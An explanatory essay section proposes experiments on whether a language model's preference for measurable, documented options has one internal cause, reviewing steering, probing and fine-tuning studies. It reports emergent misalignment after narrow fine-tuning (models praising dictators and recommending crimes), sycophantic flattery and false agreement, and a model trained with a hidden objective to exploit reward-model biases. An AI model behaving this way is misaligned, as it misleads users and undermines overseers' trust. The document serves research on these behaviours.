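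If the factor is legibility, the quirks with the largest loadings should be those in which the blind coders saw the greatest difference in legibility between the two options. If ratings of attractiveness or caution track the loadings better, the factor probably reflects that trait instead. The researcher can put all the ratings into one regression, but the estimates will be imprecise if the ratings are correlated. If the ratings of legibility and caution correlate at 0.8 across the quirks, estimating their separate effects with the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.8 times as many quirks as it would if they were uncorrelated.

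## Tests inside the model and in its training

Comparing the behaviour of many models can show that quirks vary together, but not whether anything inside a single model connects them. Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can test this more directly. They can look for an internal direction, change it and see which quirks change too, or train the model further on one quirk and measure the others. Nobody seems to have done either with quirks that favour legible options, and the evidence from other traits, mainly harmful advice and flattery, is mixed.

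### How to find a direction and change it

Each layer of a model produces a long list of activations for every word or part of a word. In Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, each list has 5,120 numbers. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for a direction that tracks agreement with false claims. They recorded the activations for answers that agreed with a user's mistake and for answers that didn't, averaged each group, and subtracted:

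w = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it).

If the examples are otherwise alike, everything except the behaviour cancels out, and w is the internal direction for that behaviour at that layer.

An example with two-number lists shows how researchers change the strength of a trait. Suppose the direction, scaled to length 1, is u = (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is h = (5, 0). The strength of the trait is 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4. To strengthen it, a researcher adds a multiple of u. Adding 2u gives (6.6, 1.2), which has a strength of 6. To remove the trait, the researcher subtracts 4u, which gives (1.8, −2.4), with a strength of 0. The model then continues its computation from the altered numbers. If the behaviour becomes more or less common, the direction affects it. Researchers sometimes remove several directions at once, and call such a set a subspace.

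Persona vectors automate the search for a direction. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of a trait, and researchers can then subtract the resulting direction to suppress the trait, or watch it to monitor the model. An experimenter could describe a lean toward measurable, documentable and standardized options in a sentence and soon have a direction for it. But the method subtracts one average of the model's activations from another, which always gives a direction, whether or not the model uses it, and any large enough change to the activations may alter the model's answers. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the test with random directions of the same length.

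### When random directions work as well

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why that check matters. The study covered four families of bias: errors of judgement (such as anchoring on an irrelevant figure), sensitivity to the order of information, social stereotypes, and response habits (such as picking the first answer).

Huang and colleagues first tried to find these biases inside the models by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell biased prompts from control prompts. The probe instead learned to detect the instruction to think carefully that began the control prompts, so it was right more than 99 per cent of the time, even at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. They then gave both sets of prompts guidance about the same mental shortcut, one recommending it and the other warning against it. The probes were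 still over 93 per cent accurate on average. But a recommendation and a warning are also instructions, so these probes may detect what the prompt recommends instead of whether the model is biased.

Subtracting the directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. However, Huang and colleagues also tested random directions at a fixed strength, and these lowered the bias score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.120 for the learned directions. The difference was not significant for any of the eight combinations of model and bias, and in three of them the random directions lowered the score slightly more. A direction learned from one family of biases also reduced bias in the other families almost as much as in its own, by 0.13 compared with 0.14. In their main text, Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the directions capture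 something common to many biases. In their appendix, they also consider a simpler explanation, that almost any sufficiently large disturbance lowers the score. This fits the results for random directions better.

In this study, removing a direction found in one kind of decision could reduce a lean in another, even when the direction was no better than a random one. So if removing a direction found in hiring decisions also reduced a lean in medical advice, that would not by itself be good evidence of a common cause.

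### One narrow lesson, many changed behaviours

The best evidence that one cause can shift many behaviours comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original experiment by Betley and colleagues. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began praising dictators and recommending crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, so the spread to other subjects seems to have depended on what the examples implied about their author.

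Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured which behaviours spread. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. Because some behaviours were already common, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to rise:

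Δ = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before).

If discrimination rises from 10 to 28 per cent of answers, Δ is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20. The table gives averages over the datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
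| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Narrow fine-tuning can therefore shift many behaviours at once, but it does so unevenly, and it shifted almost nothing in Qwen3.8. Domingues and colleagues think this may be because of the model's unusual architecture, which their fine-tuning method could only partly alter. Ministral's score may partly reflect damage to the model, since it also lost 6.7 points on ability tests. The researchers ran each fine-tuning only once, so some of the unevenness could be due to chance.

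They also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight questions most studies use. In 68 per cent of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. An experiment on legibility would have to report each quirk separately, because an average could hide that only two or three had changed.

#### A common cause that existed before the lesson

Nadaf then looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf gave the model the same piece of advice after two descriptions of the speaker, one as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the advice was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf did this in four domains and kept four activation directions for each. The domains' sets of directions overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

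Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers to general questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions throughout the fine-tuning, none of the answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions instead left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared directions to the model without fine-tuning it raised the rate as high as 45.4 per cent, and nearly all its answers remained coherent.

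This is close to the experiment needed to test the legibility claim, because the directions existed before the fine-tuning and Nadaf compared them with random ones. But removing them also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the model was supposed to learn, so the model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless speaker. Nadaf also matched the number of random directions but not the share of the activations they carried, and all the results come from one model.

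Timing also mattered, as removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. A direction may therefore have helped form an adviser's quirks even if removing it from the finished adviser has little effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning draws on what is already in the model.

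The eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured are obviously related, since a villain in a novel might do all of them. It is less clear what would connect a preference for central purchasing with a preference for pay by results. A model's training text does contain officials and consultants who trust only figures, so the model may have such a character to imitate, but nobody seems to have looked for one.

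#### A model with a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic audited a model that its researchers had given a hidden objective by training it to exploit the biases of reward models. The model resembles what the stronger legibility claim describes, because one objective explains habits that would otherwise look unrelated. But the researchers planted that objective deliberately, so this is evidence only that training can produce one. Such a model is most informative if its training leaves out some biases. A model that exploits those too has presumably learned a general aim, whereas one that exploits only the biases it was trained on may have learned separate habits. Reward models also have biases that don't favour legible options, such as the bias toward vague answers described earlier, so even a general aim of getting high scores from them would not amount to a lean toward legible options.

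### Behaviours that share only a name

Researchers often give sycophancy a single score. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether agreeing with a user's mistake and flattering the user are the same thing. They used simple sums and facts that the model got right when asked neutrally. The model shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine agreement if it agrees with a user who claims that the answer is 6. They counted phrases such as "You are brilliant" as praise, whatever the answer.

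In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had little in common with either at any layer.

Changing one behaviour mostly had little effect on the others. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two changed by 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. On harder questions about common misconceptions, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour about 4.5 times as much as the others. There was no comparable test of praise on realistic conversations.

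Measurement, documentation and standardization may be separate in the same way. If so, a model could overrate figures without overrating written records, and removing one tendency would leave the other in place. Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain how researchers could miss this. A direction calculated from examples that mix flattery and false agreement overlaps with the directions for both, so adding or subtracting it changes both, and they look like one trait. An experimenter who mixed measurable, documented and standardized options in one set of examples could make the same mistake. Researchers can avoid it by finding a separate direction for each property and testing whether adding or subtracting that direction changes the other two.

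In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three motives for agreeing with a user: keeping the peace, winning approval and avoiding conflict. The motives fell between one trait and several, since they shared a dominant direction but the model's activations also distinguished them perfectly from the middle layers onward. Adding the directions for winning approval to a neutral conversation recovered 98 per cent of the full change in behaviour, compared with 86 per cent for keeping the peace and only 40 per cent for avoiding conflict. But removing the directions from a sycophantic conversation had less than 7 per cent of the effect of disabling the whole layer, apparently because the model had other ways to produce the same behaviour. A test that only removes directions could therefore miss a shared one.

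### A direction for numbers is not a preference

The easiest way to look for a legibility direction would be to contrast prompts that contain figures with prompts that don't, but this could easily produce a direction for numbers instead. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* how entangled different quantities are inside a model. They trained probes to read one quantity, such as the area of a place or a person's birth year, and found that many of the probes also tracked other quantities. One probe, trained on the year people started work, predicted their birth year better than the probe trained on birth years.

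Irrelevant numbers also affected the models' answers. Takagi and colleagues put up to eight sample questions and answers before the real question. With more examples, the model's answer moved further toward the size of the numbers in them, and the effect was stronger in smaller models.

Removing a direction for numbers could therefore change a model's advice for the wrong reason. The clinic manager's model might stop recommending the reminders because it could no longer use the vendor's figures properly. It would appear to have stopped favouring measurable options, but its advice would be worse.

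### Removing a direction found in one domain

The decisive test of whether a single direction in the model causes this preference would be to find a direction using hiring choices, remove it, and see whether advice changes in medicine, budgeting and planning. The experimenter would write several hundred hiring choices in which each candidate is better on one attribute, and would vary the format as in the test proposed for the clinic's reminders and calls.

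Nadaf's method is one way to find the direction. The model would read the same recommendation twice, once after a description of an adviser who trusts only figures and once after one of an adviser who weighs all evidence by its reliability. Both versions would contain the same numbers, so the direction could not simply encode their presence. It might still encode the description, as the first probe in CogBias encoded an instruction.

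The model's own choices provide a check on the direction derived from the description. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions based on the gambles that Gemma-2-9B accepted with a direction based on pairs of words about risk and safety. For hiring, the experimenter could give the model no description and measure how much moving the score changes its recommendation in each scenario. Subtracting the average activation for scenarios with small shifts from the average for those with large shifts gives a second direction. If the two directions have little in common, the model probably does not resemble the figure-loving adviser in the description.

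The direction first has to work on new hiring scenarios. Suppose that moving the score from one attribute to the other shifts recommendations by 9 points in every domain, measured the same way as *d* in the hotel example. Removing the direction cuts the shift to 3 points in hiring, while removing a random direction leaves it at 8. The net effect in hiring is 8 − 3 = 5 points. The experimenter then removes the same direction when the model gives advice in the other three domains. If the shift there falls to 5 points, and removing a random direction again leaves it at 8, the net effect is 3 points, so 3/5 = 60 per cent of the effect has transferred.

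The experimenter should decide in advance which result would refute the claim. One reasonable rule is that the single-direction claim fails for a model if removing the direction takes away at least half the shift in hiring, but less than a quarter of that effect transfers to each of the other domains, with the 95 per cent confidence intervals below a quarter. The rule should apply to adding the direction as well as removing it, because of what Jain and colleagues found.

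| Result outside hiring | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Adding and removing the direction both change the shift more than random directions do | The same direction contributes to the lean in several domains |
| Adding it changes the shift, but removing it does not | The domains share a direction, but the model has other ways to produce the lean |
| Neither changes the shift, although both worked in hiring | The single-direction claim is false for this model |
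| Random directions change it just as much | The effect comes from disturbing the model, and the test is inconclusive |

In the hotel experiment, moving the score changed the share of recommendations by 18.6 points. If the gap is the same size in a new domain, the test needs about 900 answers for each combination of format and direction to detect that a direction halves it. Showing that less than a quarter of that reduction transfers takes about 14,500, because small effects are hard to rule out. Researchers can generate that many on their own computers with an open model if they write enough different scenarios.

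The experimenter should include some scenarios in which the figure deserves more weight. In the earlier comparison of two programmes, for example, a model that switches from the precisely measured one to the vaguely measured one after the removal has lost some of its judgement. The experimenter should also test general ability. Huang and colleagues reduced errors of judgement in Qwen2.5-72B, but the change lowered the model's scores on 25 standard tests by an average of 19 points.

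The legibility direction could also turn out to represent mostly some other trait, such as caution or formality. In preliminary work on very small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) found that the direction for sycophancy was closest to the one for extraversion, but did not test whether one caused the other. The experimenter should therefore find directions for caution and formality and remove each separately. If removing caution alone reduces the lean as much as removing the legibility direction does in all four domains, caution is the better explanation.

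### Fine-tuning on one quirk

A removal test examines quirks that a model already has, while fine-tuning can test whether a single change in training shifts many of them at once. The experimenter would fine-tune a model on a few thousand hiring answers that overweight test scores, then measure its other quirks. The blind coders described earlier should supply the list of quirks to measure, which should include some where neither option is easier to measure, document or standardize, and none about hiring.

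Two control models are necessary. One would be trained on the same questions with answers that weigh the evidence correctly. The other would be trained on the same lopsided answers, but to questions in which the employer asks for a ranking by test scores alone. That request makes the answers appropriate, as the security course did in the original experiment on insecure code. If the lean spreads to other advice only when the request is absent, the model has probably learned something about how to advise, and not just a rule for ranking candidates.

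Domingues and colleagues used a measure that suits this comparison, Δ, which divides the rise by the largest rise possible. If the model recommended written policy 60 per cent of the time before the fine-tuning and 70 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If it recommended pay by results 20 per cent of the time before and 40 per cent afterwards, Δ is 0.20/0.80, also 0.25. The figures and descriptions in the scenarios need to be equally reliable, so that a rise means a stronger lean.

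If the quirks are connected, those with a legible side should shift toward that side and the rest should not change. Training another copy to overrate descriptions should push the same quirks the other way. The idea that one quirk brings the rest with it is wrong if, across several models and repeated runs, the hiring quirk grows strongly but the others move no more than in the control models.

That result would not rule out a single cause in the original training. A reward model that favours answers with figures could have affected advice on hiring, medicine and budgeting separately, giving the model several unconnected quirks. To test this, a developer would train two copies of a model with reward models that differ only in whether they favour figures. If the quirks are all weaker in the copy trained without that preference, they share that cause, whether or not anything inside the model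 connects them.

A positive result from fine-tuning would show that training can change the quirks together, but the fine-tuning might have created the connection. The removal test avoids this problem because it leaves the original model unchanged.

### What outsiders can test

Finding and removing directions requires a model's weights, which developers keep private for many of the most widely used advisers. Huang and colleagues, for example, could not include GPT-4 or Claude in their steering experiments. Outsiders can sometimes fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o, so they may still be able to run the fine-tuning test. Otherwise the developer has to run the tests, ideally after publishing which results would refute the claim.

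Results from open models may not apply to closed ones. The separation between flattery and false agreement held in several open models, which is encouraging. But the directions that Huang and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen had an average cosine similarity of only 0.01, so each model would need its own direction. The two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested were the least affected by narrow fine-tuning. If newer models are generally less affected, tests on older open models would overestimate how far a quirk spreads in current ones. Researchers could first give open and closed models the same advice questions, then choose the open models whose quirks most resemble those of the closed ones.

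Turning on written reasoning reversed Mistral's advice in the INSEAD aviation case. A direction that changes a model's immediate answers might therefore have no effect once the model reasons, or the reasoning might bring the lean back after the direction is removed. Each test should run with and without written reasoning, and the direction should be removed during the reasoning as well as the final answer.
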